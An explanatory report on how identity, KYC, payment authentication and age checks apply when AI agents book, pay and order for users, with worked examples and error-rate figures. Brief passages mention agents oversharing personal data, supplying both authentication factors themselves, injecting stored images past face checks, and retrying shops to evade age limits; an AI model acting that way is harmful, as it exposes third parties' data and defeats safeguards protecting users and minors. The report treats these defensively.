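The penalties give landlords a reason to avoid applicants whose papers look complicated, because they risk a fine if they let to the wrong person but usually risk nothing by ignoring an applicant's email. Racial discrimination is unlawful, and the Home Office has a separate code on how to avoid it, the *Draft code of practice for landlords*, but the code isn't evidence of how landlords behave.

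The government's 2015 evaluation of its pilot scheme in the West Midlands included 332 encounters in which testers posed as tenants. Landlords and letting agents were more likely to ask ethnic minority testers for more information than other testers, but the evaluation found little difference in who could get a home.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity that opposes the scheme, got a more worrying result in 2017 when it wrote to landlords as fictional tenants with different names and documents. The ethnic minority tenant fared no worse than the white one when both had British passports. But when a British tenant from an ethnic minority had no passport, 58% of landlords refused or did not reply. In a survey by the charity, 51% of landlords said the scheme made them less likely to consider foreign nationals, and 42% said the same of anyone without a British passport.

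The survey is weaker evidence than the test because it asked landlords what they would do, and not all landlords answer such questions. The comparison between tenants with and without passports is more persuasive, because prejudice against ethnic minority names alone should have put the tenant with a passport at a disadvantage too. The charity took the government to court, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted that the scheme leads some landlords to discriminate but held that the scheme was justified and therefore lawful.

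Both tests predate the current digital services, which could help or harm tenants. A British citizen without a passport may find a digital service harder to use and have to show paper documents, so a landlord who accepts only the quickest digital check would exclude some people who have the right to rent. In the charity's test, tenants lost out at the first enquiry, before any landlord had run a check. An agent writing to landlords should therefore leave its user's nationality and documents out of the first message, and supply what the check requires once a landlord is ready to let.

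### A car and a flat for three travellers

Suppose a user in Leeds asks an agent to book a hire car and a holiday flat for a week in Valencia with two friends. The user is 34 and will share the driving with one of the friends, who is 23. The other friend doesn't drive. All three have British passports, and both drivers have British licences.

| | Hire car | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| At booking | Dates, number of drivers, whether each meets the firm's age limits, the user's name, contact details and payment | Dates, number of guests, whether any are children, the user's name, contact details and payment |
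| By arrival | Registration details and licence of both drivers, the renter's signature, a check code if the firm asks for one | Registration details and signature of all three guests, each of whom shows an identity document |
| Never | Any identity details of the friend who doesn't drive | Copies of identity documents, driving licences, driving records |

The 23-year-old's age affects the price and may rule out some firms, so the agent needs it early. A Spanish business may also ask for everyone's registration details weeks ahead, because the decree requires a report after the booking as well as when the rental starts, and lists the same fields for both. Neither business needs proof of a right to rent, because that rule applies to homes in England.

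Now suppose the host messages asking for "ID for all guests". The user's email contains scans of both friends' passports from a trip last year, which the agent could easily attach. Agents in experiments have often disclosed more than a task required. But the friends sent the scans to the user for that trip, and the user's instruction to book a flat doesn't give the agent the friends' permission to share them. The host shouldn't receive copies in any case. The scans may also be out of date. If a friend has since renewed their passport, the host would report the wrong document number to the police.

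The agent should instead ask the host for its registration form and send each friend a link. Each friend can enter their own details, sign, and show their passport on arrival. If a friend would rather have the user do it, they can say so and supply the details. The agent can then fill in only those fields, and the friend would still have to sign.

If the same three people wanted to rent a flat in Leeds for a year, the landlord would have to check all of them before signing, even if only the user's name was on the agreement. Each could use their passport with a registered digital service or show it to the landlord in person. The agent could find out which services the landlord accepts and book the appointments, but each person would have to complete their own check.

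## When a payment requires the customer's identity

The user who booked the car and the flat in Valencia can pay for both without showing a passport for the payment itself. Their bank checked their identity when it opened the account, and it does not repeat the check each time they spend. Financial firms must identify their customers and verify who they are, a duty known as KYC ("know your customer"). Laws against money laundering and terrorist financing impose this duty, which normally starts when a customer opens an account or begins another lasting relationship with the firm.

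A consultation paper from AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, distinguishes a business relationship, which has an element of repetition or duration, from an occasional transaction, which takes place outside any relationship. Changing money at an airport desk is an occasional transaction. A firm must carry out checks, known as customer due diligence, on everyone with whom it starts a relationship. For occasional transactions it generally has to do so only above a threshold. The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027 according to the law firm A&L Goodbody, sets several:

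- €10,000 for occasional transactions in general.
- €1,000 for a transfer of funds through a bank or other financial firm.
- €1,000 for a crypto firm's transactions, although the firm must identify the customer and verify their identity even below that amount.
- €3,000 for cash, where the firm must at least identify the customer and verify their identity.
- €2,000 for gambling stakes or winnings.

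Linked transactions count together, so an agent that sends €250 five times through a money transfer shop has passed the €1,000 threshold. Some triggers apply at any amount, including suspicion of money laundering and doubt about whether the person the firm is dealing with is the customer or someone authorised to act for the customer. An agent that signs in with the user's password could well raise that doubt.

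### What a bank checks, step by step

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2012) sets the international standard, which countries adapt to their own legal systems. Recommendation 10 requires financial firms to identify each customer and verify their identity, establish who ultimately owns a corporate customer, understand the purpose of the relationship, and keep monitoring it. FATF covers sanctions in separate recommendations, while the EU regulation lists sanctions screening with the other steps.

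Identification means collecting the details that single out a customer, and verification means checking them against evidence. An agent can type in the details from the user's profile, but until the bank has checked them they are only claims. The American customer identification rule, which appears in eCFR's *Title 31*, requires fewer details than the EU regulation:

| | United States | EU from July 2027 |
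|---|---|---|
| Details of an individual | Name, date of birth, address, and an identification number (for a US person, the taxpayer number) | All names, place and date of birth, nationalities, place of residence, and national identification and tax numbers where they exist |
| Evidence | Documents, other methods such as a comparison with a credit agency's records, or both | An identity document, with other reliable sources where relevant, or electronic identification with a "substantial" or "high" level of assurance |

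An American bank must collect the customer's details before it opens the account but may verify them within a reasonable time afterwards. An EU bank must normally verify them first, though it may open the account earlier if it blocks transactions until the checks on identity and ownership are complete.

If the account is for a company, the bank must also identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Under the EU regulation, anyone who owns 25% or more, directly or through other companies, is a beneficial owner. The bank multiplies the shares along each chain of ownership and adds the results. Suppose the user owns 10% of a café directly and 40% of a holding company that owns half of the café. The user's total interest is 0.10 + (0.40 × 0.50) = 0.30, or 30%, so the user is a beneficial owner even though a list of the café's direct shareholders would show only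 10%. Other people may qualify because they control the company in another way, such as by having the right to appoint most of the board.

The bank then has to understand what the account is for. Where necessary, it collects information about the expected amounts, where the money comes from and goes to, and the customer's occupation. An agent filling in the form should ask the user for this information rather than guess, because the bank later compares the account's activity with the answers. If the agent enters €500 a month and the user's new business takes in €8,000, the bank may treat an honest customer as suspicious.

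Sanctions screening means checking whether the customer or a beneficial owner is on a list of people whose money firms must freeze or refuse. The bank needs the person's name, and usually a date of birth or nationality to distinguish them from a sanctioned person with the same name. EU banks will have to repeat the check regularly and whenever the authorities add someone to the lists. The American identification rule requires banks to check customers against government lists of suspected terrorists. According to guidance from FinCEN, the US financial crime agency, identifying customers does not by itself satisfy the separate rules on sanctions or on reporting suspicious activity.

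For as long as the relationship lasts, the bank compares transactions with what it knows about the customer. Under the EU regulation, it must update that information at least once a year for higher-risk customers and at least every five years for others. Agents may complicate this monitoring. A sudden run of purchases from ten unfamiliar shops at three in the morning looks like card theft, but the customer might have asked an agent to furnish a flat.

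The details of the EU regime are not final. AMLA (2026) has closed its consultation on the technical standards for due diligence but has not yet published the results. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, banks can update existing customers' files over time, starting with the highest-risk customers, and will not have to re-check everyone by July 2027.

### Whether the customer approved this payment

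Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who holds an account, while authentication establishes whether that customer is the one authorizing a particular payment. A thief with the user's phone and PIN can spend money from an account even if the bank correctly identified its owner.

UK and EU law requires payment firms to apply strong customer authentication when a user initiates an electronic payment (Freshfields, 2026). The customer must supply at least two independent factors from different categories: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the approval must also be specific to an amount and a payee, so that a fraudster cannot divert the payment. There are exemptions, including one for many online payments of up to €30.

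An agent can work within this system if the user approves the payment at the end. For example, the user asks for a printer under €150, the agent finds a shop and a price, and the user confirms both with a phone and a fingerprint. Problems arise if the user wants the agent to complete the purchase alone, because "any good printer under €150" specifies neither the payee nor the exact amount. An agent that knows the password and can read the bank's codes on the user's phone can also supply both factors itself. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, concludes that rules designed for payments started by humans are poorly suited to agents that make many transactions on a consumer's behalf.

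Some payments, such as subscription charges, don't need fresh authentication because the merchant initiates them under an earlier agreement. These are called merchant-initiated transactions (MITs). Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request will not count as one under the EU's forthcoming Payment Services Regulation. He bases this on his reading of the Council's first-reading position. The customer can still give standing permission to the merchant itself. For example, a user who wants a case of wine every month can authorise one shop to keep charging for it. If an agent picked a different shop each month, the user would need to authenticate each purchase unless an exemption applied.

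PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Even correct authentication leaves this gap, which technology companies propose to fill with mandates, signed records of what the user has allowed the agent to buy or pay.

British regulators have moved quickly from asking about agents to planning rules for them:

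- In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments", as Payment Expert (2026) reported.
- From July to October the Treasury consulted on reforming payment law. The consultancy Buckingham Capital Consulting notes that it asked about authentication and liability when an AI agent pays.
- In October the FCA announced plans for a framework that would cover an agent's identity, its delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).
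- In November it published guidance for firms that build or use agents. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that its main concern is agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, borrow or invest. Firms must work out which of these activities need authorisation.

The UK government has also confirmed that it will begin removing requirements on strong authentication, according to a joint response by the FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). The Treasury's consultation proposed moving detailed technical requirements from legislation into FCA rules, which are easier to amend, so the change need not mean weaker checks. None of these steps yet allows a bank to skip authentication because an agent placed the order. The law firm Osborne Clarke sees no general obstacle to payments by agents in the EU, but says authority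 must be delegated in a way that satisfies the existing rules.

### An agent pays a shop with the user's card

Suppose an agent buys a €40 kettle. The bank that issued the card identified the user when the account opened, and the firm that processes the shop's payments identified the shop. The shop does not have to identify anyone, because the due diligence rules do not cover ordinary retailers. It needs only a valid payment and a delivery address.

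A passport scan would help the shop little, because it cannot show that the bank approved the payment or that the user wanted a kettle. The shop would also have to protect a document it doesn't need. If the shop fears a stolen card, it can ask the card's issuer to authenticate the payment, and card networks generally make the issuer bear the fraud loss on a payment it has authenticated. The law firm Linklaters raises a better question for merchants, which is how they can prove that the cardholder authorised a payment an agent initiated. Because this question concerns authority, merchants need the record of the user's approval to answer it.

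The same applies if the agent pays by bank transfer through a payment initiation service, a firm that starts a transfer from the user's account at the user's request. Under the EU regulation, the merchant is that firm's customer, so the firm checks the merchant rather than every buyer.

Gambling companies and dealers in certain high-value goods are exceptions because they have their own due diligence duties. A jeweller, for example, may need to identify the buyer of a €15,000 watch. Sanctions law also applies to many businesses besides banks. A shop must not knowingly sell to a sanctioned person, but this does not oblige it to collect a passport from every customer.

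### An agent opens an account for the user

Here the bank must identify the user, even if software filled in the form. The FFIEC's manual for American bank examiners, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, explains that when an agent opens an account for another person, the customer is the person represented. "Agent" there means a human agent, but the principle extends easily to software, since software cannot own the money in the account. As an exception, American law treats an adult who opens an account for a child as the customer.

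The EU regulation requires a bank to identify any person claiming to act for the customer and to verify that they have permission to do so. The required details include a date of birth and nationalities, which an AI agent does not have. The sensible reading is that the user is the applicant and the agent is a tool that, like a web browser, does not need to be identified. This reading is harder to maintain if the platform submits applications in its own name as the user's representative. The platform is a company with a registered office and legal representatives, so the bank could identify it, and might have to. Checks on the agent itself, sometimes called KYA ("know your agent"), would be in addition to KYC and could not replace it.

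The agent can compare accounts, explain the fees and fill in the name and address. It should then hand over to the user, who reads the terms and shows an identity document or uses an electronic identity. Before opening an account, American banks must notify customers that they are requesting information to verify their identity, and they may post this notice on a website. If only the agent visits that page, the bank has probably complied, but the user may not expect an identity check unless the agent passes the notice on.

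### An agent sends money to someone else

Suppose a user asks an agent to send €600 to a cousin in another country. Each bank has already identified its own customer and does not have to collect identity documents from the other bank's customer. The payment carries names and account details so that the banks can screen and trace it. In the euro area, the sender's bank must also offer to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number. The agent therefore needs the cousin's name and account number, but has no reason to ask for a passport.

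When a user without an account sends a one-off transfer through a money transfer firm, the EU's €1,000 threshold applies. An agent that sends €600 through the same firm every month is unlikely to stay below that threshold for long. The transfers may count as linked, or the repetition may create a business relationship, which requires due diligence regardless of the amount.

None of these checks would catch a fraudster who has an account in their own name. In the UK, people tricked into paying fraudsters made 126,000 claims between October 2024 and June 2025, according to the FCA and PSR. British banks generally have to reimburse such victims, but the rule assumes that the fraudster deceived a person. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* asks who should bear the loss when the fraudster tricks the agent, and warns that regulation has not caught up. A cautious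 agent would ask the user to confirm any new payee through a channel that the fraudster's message did not supply, for example by ringing the cousin if an email says the cousin has changed banks.

### An agent pays from a stablecoin wallet it controls

A stablecoin is a digital token designed to match the value of a currency such as the euro or dollar. A stablecoin wallet holds the cryptographic keys needed to spend the tokens, and is different from a wallet that stores credentials. Saying that the agent "controls" a stablecoin wallet does not specify which person or company can move the money.

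If the platform keeps the keys on its servers and can use them, it is probably holding crypto-assets for its users. In the EU it would then need authorisation and would have to identify each user, as an exchange does. A company that transfers stablecoins as a payment service may also need a payment licence. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) advised national authorities on what to do after 2 March 2026, the end of a transition period in which crypto firms could provide such services while they waited for a licence.

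If the keys exist only on the user's own device, the wallet is self-hosted and there may be no firm in the transaction with a duty to identify anyone. An agent could pay a shop that also has a self-hosted wallet without anyone asking who either party is. Checks apply when a crypto firm is involved, for instance when the shop is a customer of a firm that converts its stablecoins into euros. The EU regulation requires that firm to assess the risk of the incoming payment and take at least one measure in response. It can identify the person behind the self-hosted wallet and verify their identity, request more information about the origin of the tokens, monitor the transactions more closely, or take another suitable measure. An agent paying from such a wallet should be ready for a request for the user's identity, although many payments will go through without one.

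### Relying on a check that another firm has done

A user with accounts at two banks has proved the same identity twice, and an agent that opens accounts easily could make this repetition much more frequent. The EBF (2026), which represents European banks, has asked AMLA to avoid unnecessary repeat checks when a customer's identity has already been properly established.

The EU regulation allows a firm to rely on another firm's customer checks only if the other firm is itself subject to due diligence rules and supervision. Reliance covers the customer's identity, the beneficial owners and the purpose of the relationship, but not sanctions screening or monitoring. The relying firm must also obtain the necessary information, have a written agreement, and be able to get copies of the identity data and supporting documents within five working days. It remains responsible for the other firm's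 mistakes.

American banks may rely on another financial institution if doing so is reasonable in the circumstances, a federal regulator supervises that institution, and the institution certifies every year under a contract that it has carried out its anti-money-laundering programme. When US regulators adopted the rule in 2003, they were more lenient about liability than the EU, saying that a bank which meets these conditions will not be held responsible for the other institution's failure.

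An AI platform that checked a user's passport at sign-up doesn't qualify under either system, because it is not a supervised financial firm. A European bank could outsource document collection to the platform, but the bank would remain fully liable for the platform's work. The bank must also tell its supervisor in advance, and it may not outsource the decision to accept a customer or the customer's risk rating. An agent's report that its user has already passed KYC therefore gives a bank, at most, a reason to contact the firm that did the check.

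### The case for and against a "KYC passed" proof

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes zkKYC, a method that would replace the exchange of documents with cryptography. An approved institution checks a person and signs a credential. The person's device then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement such as "KYC approved" or "not sanctioned" is true and reveals nothing else. The recipient checks the institution's signature and the proof without seeing a name or passport number. In the paper's wider system, users complete this step before they publicly register an agent as theirs.

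There is a strong privacy case for having the agent carry only a proof, because it then cannot disclose the user's passport to the wrong website. The user also wouldn't have to photograph the same passport for each new service. Industry is interested, and *AMLA Consultation Paper on draft RTS on Customer Due Diligence*, from the trade body Global Digital Finance, recommends that AMLA clarify how firms may use privacy-preserving methods.

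A bank cannot meet its current duties with a proof that shows only that the customer passed the checks. The EU regulation requires it to obtain the customer's names, date of birth, nationalities and address, which the proof is designed to hide. A "not sanctioned" proof can also become false if a government later adds the customer to a sanctions list. Without the customer's name, the bank could not detect the change itself and would need a new proof from someone who could. The bank would also struggle to monitor transactions over time, because it has to compare them with what it knows about the customer.

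"Passed" also means different things at different firms. A bank may approve a nurse for a current account after standard checks, while a firm that handles large international transfers would want to know where the money came from. Under the regulation, the extent of due diligence depends on the risks of the particular relationship, so approval at one firm doesn't establish that the customer would pass at another. Lin and colleagues say the recipient confirms regulatory compliance without access to the underlying data. That may be true for a rule that requires only one attribute, but it overstates what the method can do for customer due diligence in the EU.

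A proof could still save work if the issuing bank also sent the required details, encrypted, to the new bank, but the banks would then be sharing identity data faster, not avoiding the need to share it. Where no law requires the recipient to know the customer, a "KYC passed" proof would be legally acceptable, but it would often prove more than the recipient needs. For example, a forum that wants to keep out children needs to know a user's age, and a marketplace that wants to keep out banned sellers needs to recognise them if they return, but neither needs to know that a bank was satisfied about the source of a customer's income.

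### Why passing a bank's check is not proof of age for alcohol

A valid "KYC passed" proof doesn't establish that a wine shop's customer is an adult. It shows only that a bank identified the customer, and banks also open accounts for children, so a seventeen-year-old with a current account and a debit card has passed KYC too.

The bank holds the account holder's verified date of birth and could use it to issue a different statement, "over 18". Where the minimum age is 18, that would show that the account holder is old enough, but the shop would still need evidence that the account holder is the person placing the order. In England and Wales, the statement would count as digital proof of age only if the bank and the shop also met the conditions that took effect in September 2026.

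The rules on reliance let one financial firm use another's customer checks to satisfy anti-money-laundering law, but they don't transfer a seller's duty under the Licensing Act to the buyer's bank.

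## How certain an age or identity check must be

A wine shop that receives the answer "over 18" needs some idea of how often such answers are wrong, and this depends first on how someone arrived at the answer. Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026), in *Age Assurance Online*, a technical assessment of age checks on the internet, cover methods that fall into four broad kinds:

- Self-declaration: the user types a birth date or ticks a box, and nobody checks it.
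- Estimation: software works out a likely age from something it can measure, usually a face.
- Inference: a firm draws a conclusion from existing records, for example that the holder of a credit card is an adult.
- Verification: someone checks the birth date against an authoritative source, such as a passport or the records of the body that issued it.

The categories of age check overlap. Some platforms predict a user's age from their behaviour, which Rescorla and colleagues treat as estimation. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases age assurance technology trial findings* defines inference as using existing information, which would cover the same predictions. Identity checks also vary in certainty, from a typed name to a passport compared with a face. Even verification can fail, because a user may present an older brother's genuine passport.

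### Twenty minors and 288 adults

An age or identity check can let through someone it should have stopped (a false acceptance), such as a minor buying wine or an impostor opening an account, or stop someone it should have let through (a false rejection). A stricter check usually produces fewer false acceptances but more false rejections, so a single "accuracy" figure doesn't show the chosen balance between the two.

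Suppose a wine shop receives 10,000 orders from agents, of which 400 come from minors. Its online check wrongly accepts 5% of minors and wrongly rejects 3% of adults:

- Of the 400 minors, 20 get through (400 × 0.05) and 380 do not.
- Of the 9,600 adults, 288 are refused (9,600 × 0.03) and 9,312 get through.

The check has a lower error rate for adults than for minors, but it makes far more errors on adults because they place 24 times as many orders. Adults account for 288 of the 668 refusals, or 43%. If only 40 of the 10,000 orders came from minors, the same check would refuse 38 minors and about 299 adults, so nearly nine in ten refusals would be mistakes. When an order is refused on age grounds, the platform therefore shouldn't conclude that its user is a child.

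Now the shop adds a check at the door, where the driver wrongly accepts 20% of minors. Multiplying the rates gives 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, so four of the 400 minors would get their wine. But this is right only if the two failures are independent, meaning that a minor who got past the online check is no more likely than any other minor to get past the driver. The general formula is:

P(both checks fail) = P(online check fails) × P(driver fails, given that the online check failed)

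If the online check judged faces, the 20 minors who passed are probably the ones who look oldest, and the driver might accept 12 of them instead of four. If both checks accept the same borrowed ID, all 20 could get through. Minors who used a parent's account passed for reasons unrelated to appearance, so the driver's usual 20% failure rate is a fair guess for them. The failure rate of about half that Williams and Ribisl found for drivers' checks suits this calculation because every order that reached a driver had already got past the checkout.

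The second check also turns away some adult customers. If the driver wrongly refuses 1% of adults, another 93 don't receive their wine, bringing the total to 381.

When a person can choose between checks and has to pass only one, the overall error rate can differ from that of any single check. Rescorla and colleagues point out that people who want to cheat can keep trying different methods until one works. If a minor's agent tries twenty shops, each with an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting the order, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If all twenty use the same age-check firm and it gives the same answer each time, the chance stays at 5%. Alternatives can also help honest adults less than the error rates suggest, because the same obstacle can rule out several methods. For example, someone who covers their face for religious reasons may be unable to use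 either a face scan or a photo ID.

### What "medium" confidence means

How often an identity check accepts impostors is hard to measure because successful impostors go unnoticed. Governments therefore grade the checking process instead. The "medium" level in England's rules on digital proof of age comes from a government guide, Good Practice Guide 45 (GPG 45).

GPG 45 scores an identity check on five criteria: how strong the evidence is, whether the evidence is genuine, whether the identity has existed over time, whether it shows signs of fraud, and whether it belongs to the person claiming it. Particular combinations of scores give low, medium, high or very high confidence. A service can reach medium confidence with one strong document, for example by comparing the photograph in a chipped passport with the customer's face. It can also combine weaker documents with other checks, such as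 checking that the person has used the identity for some time.

One company can check the identity and another can deliver the proof of age. OfDIA's *What are the certification requirements for digital verification services* (2026) describes an arrangement in which one service verifies the identity, another derives the proof of age from it, and a wallet stores only that proof. Both the identity service and the service that presents the proof must be on the government's register, but assessors apply GPG 45 only to the identity service. A shop that wants to confirm the "medium" level therefore has to look up the identity service's register entry, which lists the levels the service can achieve, according to OfDIA's *Progress towards enabling the use of digital verification services for alcohol sales* (2026).

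The American equivalent comes from NIST, the US standards institute, whose guidelines SP 800-63-4 set three identity assurance levels:

| Level | Evidence | How the service links it to the person |
|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One item rated at least "fair", such as a bank account or student card | Basic steps, such as a code sent to a confirmed phone number |
| IAL2 | One "superior" item, such as a chipped passport, or a "strong" item, such as a driving licence, plus a "fair" one | A face comparison, or another route such as a code sent to a confirmed address |
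| IAL3 | Evidence under stricter rules | An on-site session with trained staff, who collect a biometric such as a fingerprint |

NIST grades later sign-ins on a separate scale, from a single password up to a hardware key that resists phishing. A user whose identity was verified at IAL2 can still protect the account with a weak password, and an order from that account is then only as trustworthy as the password.

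The British and American levels don't come with percentages, so a shop can't replace the 5% in the calculation above with "medium". If the service has examined a genuine passport and matched it to the right person, the birth date is practically certain. But the document may have been forged or borrowed, and the person who passed the check in January may not be the one holding the phone in June. For alcohol, the most likely impostor lives in the same house. A code posted to the home address is a reasonable defence against a distant fraudster, but not against a teenager who opens a parent's letter.

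### Guessing age from a face

Facial age estimation requires no document. A neural network trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the person's age, and the service compares that estimate with a threshold (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining facial age estimation*). Alcohol sellers in England are not allowed to use it, but researchers have tested its accuracy more thoroughly than that of most other methods.

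People look much the same on their eighteenth birthday as they did the day before, so errors near the threshold are unavoidable. Australia's 2025 trial of more than 60 technologies included a system from Yoti, a British age-check firm. Rescorla and colleagues cite an Australian test in which Yoti's estimates for 18-year-olds were off by an average of one year. But the trial's figures show the system would accept 25% of 17-year-olds and reject more than half of 18-year-olds if the threshold were set at 18.

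The largest evaluation is NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), which tested algorithms on about eleven million official photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. NIST keeps adding algorithms, and by August 2025 the results covered 33. On the immigration office photographs, the average error in estimated age for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst. These photographs have plain backgrounds and good lighting. Most algorithms did worse on webcam pictures taken at the border, which are probably closer to what a user would send from a dimly lit room.

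Estimates also vary between photos of the same person. Hanaoka and colleagues tested the algorithms on self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took daily in much the same pose. Even the steadiest algorithm's estimates had a standard deviation of about two years. A seventeen-year-old who fails may therefore pass on the next attempt with different glasses or lighting. A service could limit attempts by remembering who has failed, but Rescorla and colleagues note that it would then keep records on people who are disproportionately likely to be children.

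An agent that controls the browser on a laptop may be able to supply a stored or generated picture in place of the live camera feed, which is known as an injection attack. A face check for an agent's order should therefore run on the user's own phone, where the software can usually make such an attack harder.

### Why shops challenge people who look under 25

British shops have long used a buffer to allow for uncertainty in judging age. Under a policy called Challenge 25, staff ask for ID from anyone who looks under 25, although the legal age is 18. Software can apply the same rule by accepting people whose estimated age is 25 or more and sending everyone else to a stronger check, such as an ID document. Adults sent to that check can still complete the purchase if they have the document.

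NIST reports error rates for several challenge ages. Applied to the 10,000 orders above, its figures for an algorithm from Regula, one of the more accurate entrants, give these results:

| Challenge age | Minors accepted, of 400 | Adults sent to another check, of 9,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 8 | 662 |
| 25 | 1 | 1,210 |
| 28 | Fewer than 1 | 1,824 |
| 31 | Fewer than 1 | 2,448 |

The calculation assumes the minors are 13 to 17, mostly towards the older end, and the adults are spread evenly between 18 and 71. Raising the challenge age from 22 to 25 stops about seven more minors and diverts about 550 more adults. Raising it from 25 to 28 stops less than one more minor and diverts about 600 more adults, so 25 is a sensible choice for this shop.

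Inaccurate software causes very little of the inconvenience. Seven of the 54 years from 18 to 71 fall below 25, so a perfect estimator would still send 13% of these adults to the stronger check, slightly more than Regula's algorithm does. If an agent already knows that its user is 22, it should skip the face scan and go straight to the stronger check, because even a correct estimate would fall below 25.

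The buffer must also suit the legal age. The best algorithm in the August 2025 results judged 1.9% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or older, but 10.2% of 20-year-olds. A challenge age of 25 would therefore let about one in ten 20-year-olds buy alcohol in the United States, where the minimum age is 21. With a challenge age of 28, the lowest error rate for 20-year-olds was 3.1%. The choice of software matters as much as the buffer, since the weakest algorithm judged 52% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or older.

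According to Rescorla and colleagues, the Australian trial described a two-year buffer as typical, while Yoti recommends three to five years for sectors such as alcohol and gambling. Newer software still needs a buffer. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the leading algorithm in May 2026 had a false acceptance rate of 1.7% under Challenge 25, plus or minus one percentage point. That rate is probably for 17-year-olds, in which case it is not clearly better than the 1.9% rate from August 2025.

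### Errors fall unevenly

An age check with a low average error rate can still have a high error rate for one group. In NIST's August 2025 results, Regula's algorithm classified 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa as 25 or older, compared with 0.3% of boys of the same age and region. NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. Among all 14- to 17-year-olds, 30 of the 33 algorithms wrongly accepted a larger share of girls than boys.

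A new version of an algorithm can also improve results for one group and not another. One algorithm from the developer Neurotechnology accepted 84% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa and 36% of those born in East Asia. The company's next version cut the West African figure to 10%, but the East Asian figure barely changed, at 37%. A seller who looked only at the West African result would wrongly think the problem had been solved for both groups.

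The volumes of Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial differ in emphasis. *Part A*, the main report, concludes that systems performed "broadly consistently across demographic groups, including Indigenous populations". *Part D*, the volume on estimation, reports that some systems were less accurate near age thresholds for non-Caucasian users, older adults and female-presenting users, and that Indigenous people were underrepresented. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* describes a Guardian analysis of the trial's data that found lower accuracy for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background.

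The more detailed findings deserve more weight, because performance can be broadly consistent overall and still differ at 17 and 18, where a small shift in the estimate changes the decision. Biometric Update reports that the gaps are narrowing among the newest algorithms in NIST's evaluation. Until they close, a seller that uses facial age estimation should ask for error rates by group at its own threshold and offer another method to anyone the software rejects.

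### Age signals a platform already has

An agent's platform may already have several indications of the user's age before a shop asks for it. The simplest is the birth date in the account. Teenagers have a reason to claim to be older but little reason to claim to be younger, so a birth date that makes the user fifteen is fairly good evidence that the user is a minor, while one that makes the user thirty is weak evidence that the user is an adult.

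Some platforms also predict age from behaviour. According to Rescorla and colleagues, OpenAI predicts a ChatGPT user's age from how long the account has existed, long-term patterns of use and the age the user stated. If the user is predicted to be a minor, ChatGPT switches to settings that limit sensitive content. Rescorla and colleagues found little independent research on how accurate such predictions are. They also note that a prediction needs a history of activity, so a teenager can avoid being classed as a minor by opening a new account. If a family shares one account, the prediction may describe the parent when the child is placing the order.

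From 2027, a California law known as AB 1043 will require operating system providers to ask for a user's birth date or age at account setup and to send apps one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. CalMatters' *AB 1043* (2025) explains that developers must treat this bracket as the main indicator of age unless they have clear evidence to the contrary. An agent's platform may well have such evidence, for instance if a user in the adult bracket mentions turning 16 next week.

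The signal is convenient and reveals little, since an app receives an age bracket instead of a birth date. But the law requires neither an ID upload nor a biometric scan, according to IEEE's *California's Online Age Verification Bill*. The bracket may therefore be based only on what someone typed when setting up the device, which is fairly reliable when a parent sets up a child's tablet honestly but less so when a teenager sets up their own phone and can enter any age.

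According to the California Assembly's analysis, *AB 1043* (2025), developers can rely on the bracket to comply with other California laws that require age verification. That can't work for wine, whatever the signal's legal status, because the drinking age in California is 21. The highest bracket starts at 18, so the app receives the same signal for a nineteen-year-old as for a fifty-year-old.

Britain has not decided what operating systems and app stores should do. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* leaves the question open, and the regulator plans to publish a separate report on app stores by January 2027.

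A platform should not count these signals as independent evidence. A user who typed a false birth date on a new phone probably typed the same one into the chatbot, and the prediction model may use it too. The three signals may then agree only because they rely on the same false date.

### When to stop a purchase and when to complete it

A platform can justifiably pause a purchase on evidence that would be too weak to justify completing it. An adult whose wine order is paused by mistake spends a minute proving their age, but if the platform lets a child's order through by mistake, the child may get the wine and the shop may have committed an offence.

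| Evidence | Can it justify stopping the order? | Can it justify completing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date typed into the account | Yes, if it puts the user under the legal age | No |
| Age predicted from behaviour | Yes, until the user passes a stronger check | No |
| Bracket from the operating system | Yes, if the whole bracket is under the legal age | Not for alcohol |
| Face estimate | Yes, below the challenge age, until the user passes a stronger check | Only above the challenge age, and where the law accepts estimation |
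| Birth date verified against an authoritative source | Yes | Yes, as regards age, if the seller's rules accept the source and the date belongs to this user |

For most of these signals, an agent that stops should ask for better evidence. Rescorla and colleagues observe that a failed age check usually shows only that the service couldn't confirm the user's age, so the service should invite the user to try another method. But if a verified birth date shows that the user is sixteen, the agent should not look for a more lenient shop.

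The table applies to goods with a legal age limit and no guarantee of a later check. A typed birth date is enough for a car hire quote, because staff will see the licence at pick-up, but not for wine that will be left on a doorstep.

Suppose a 34-year-old teacher uses an agent mainly to prepare lessons for fourteen-year-olds, and the platform's model predicts that she is a teenager. When she orders wine, the platform is right to pause and ask for verified proof of age. Once she provides it, her verified date of birth should replace the prediction, or she will have to prove her age again each time she orders.

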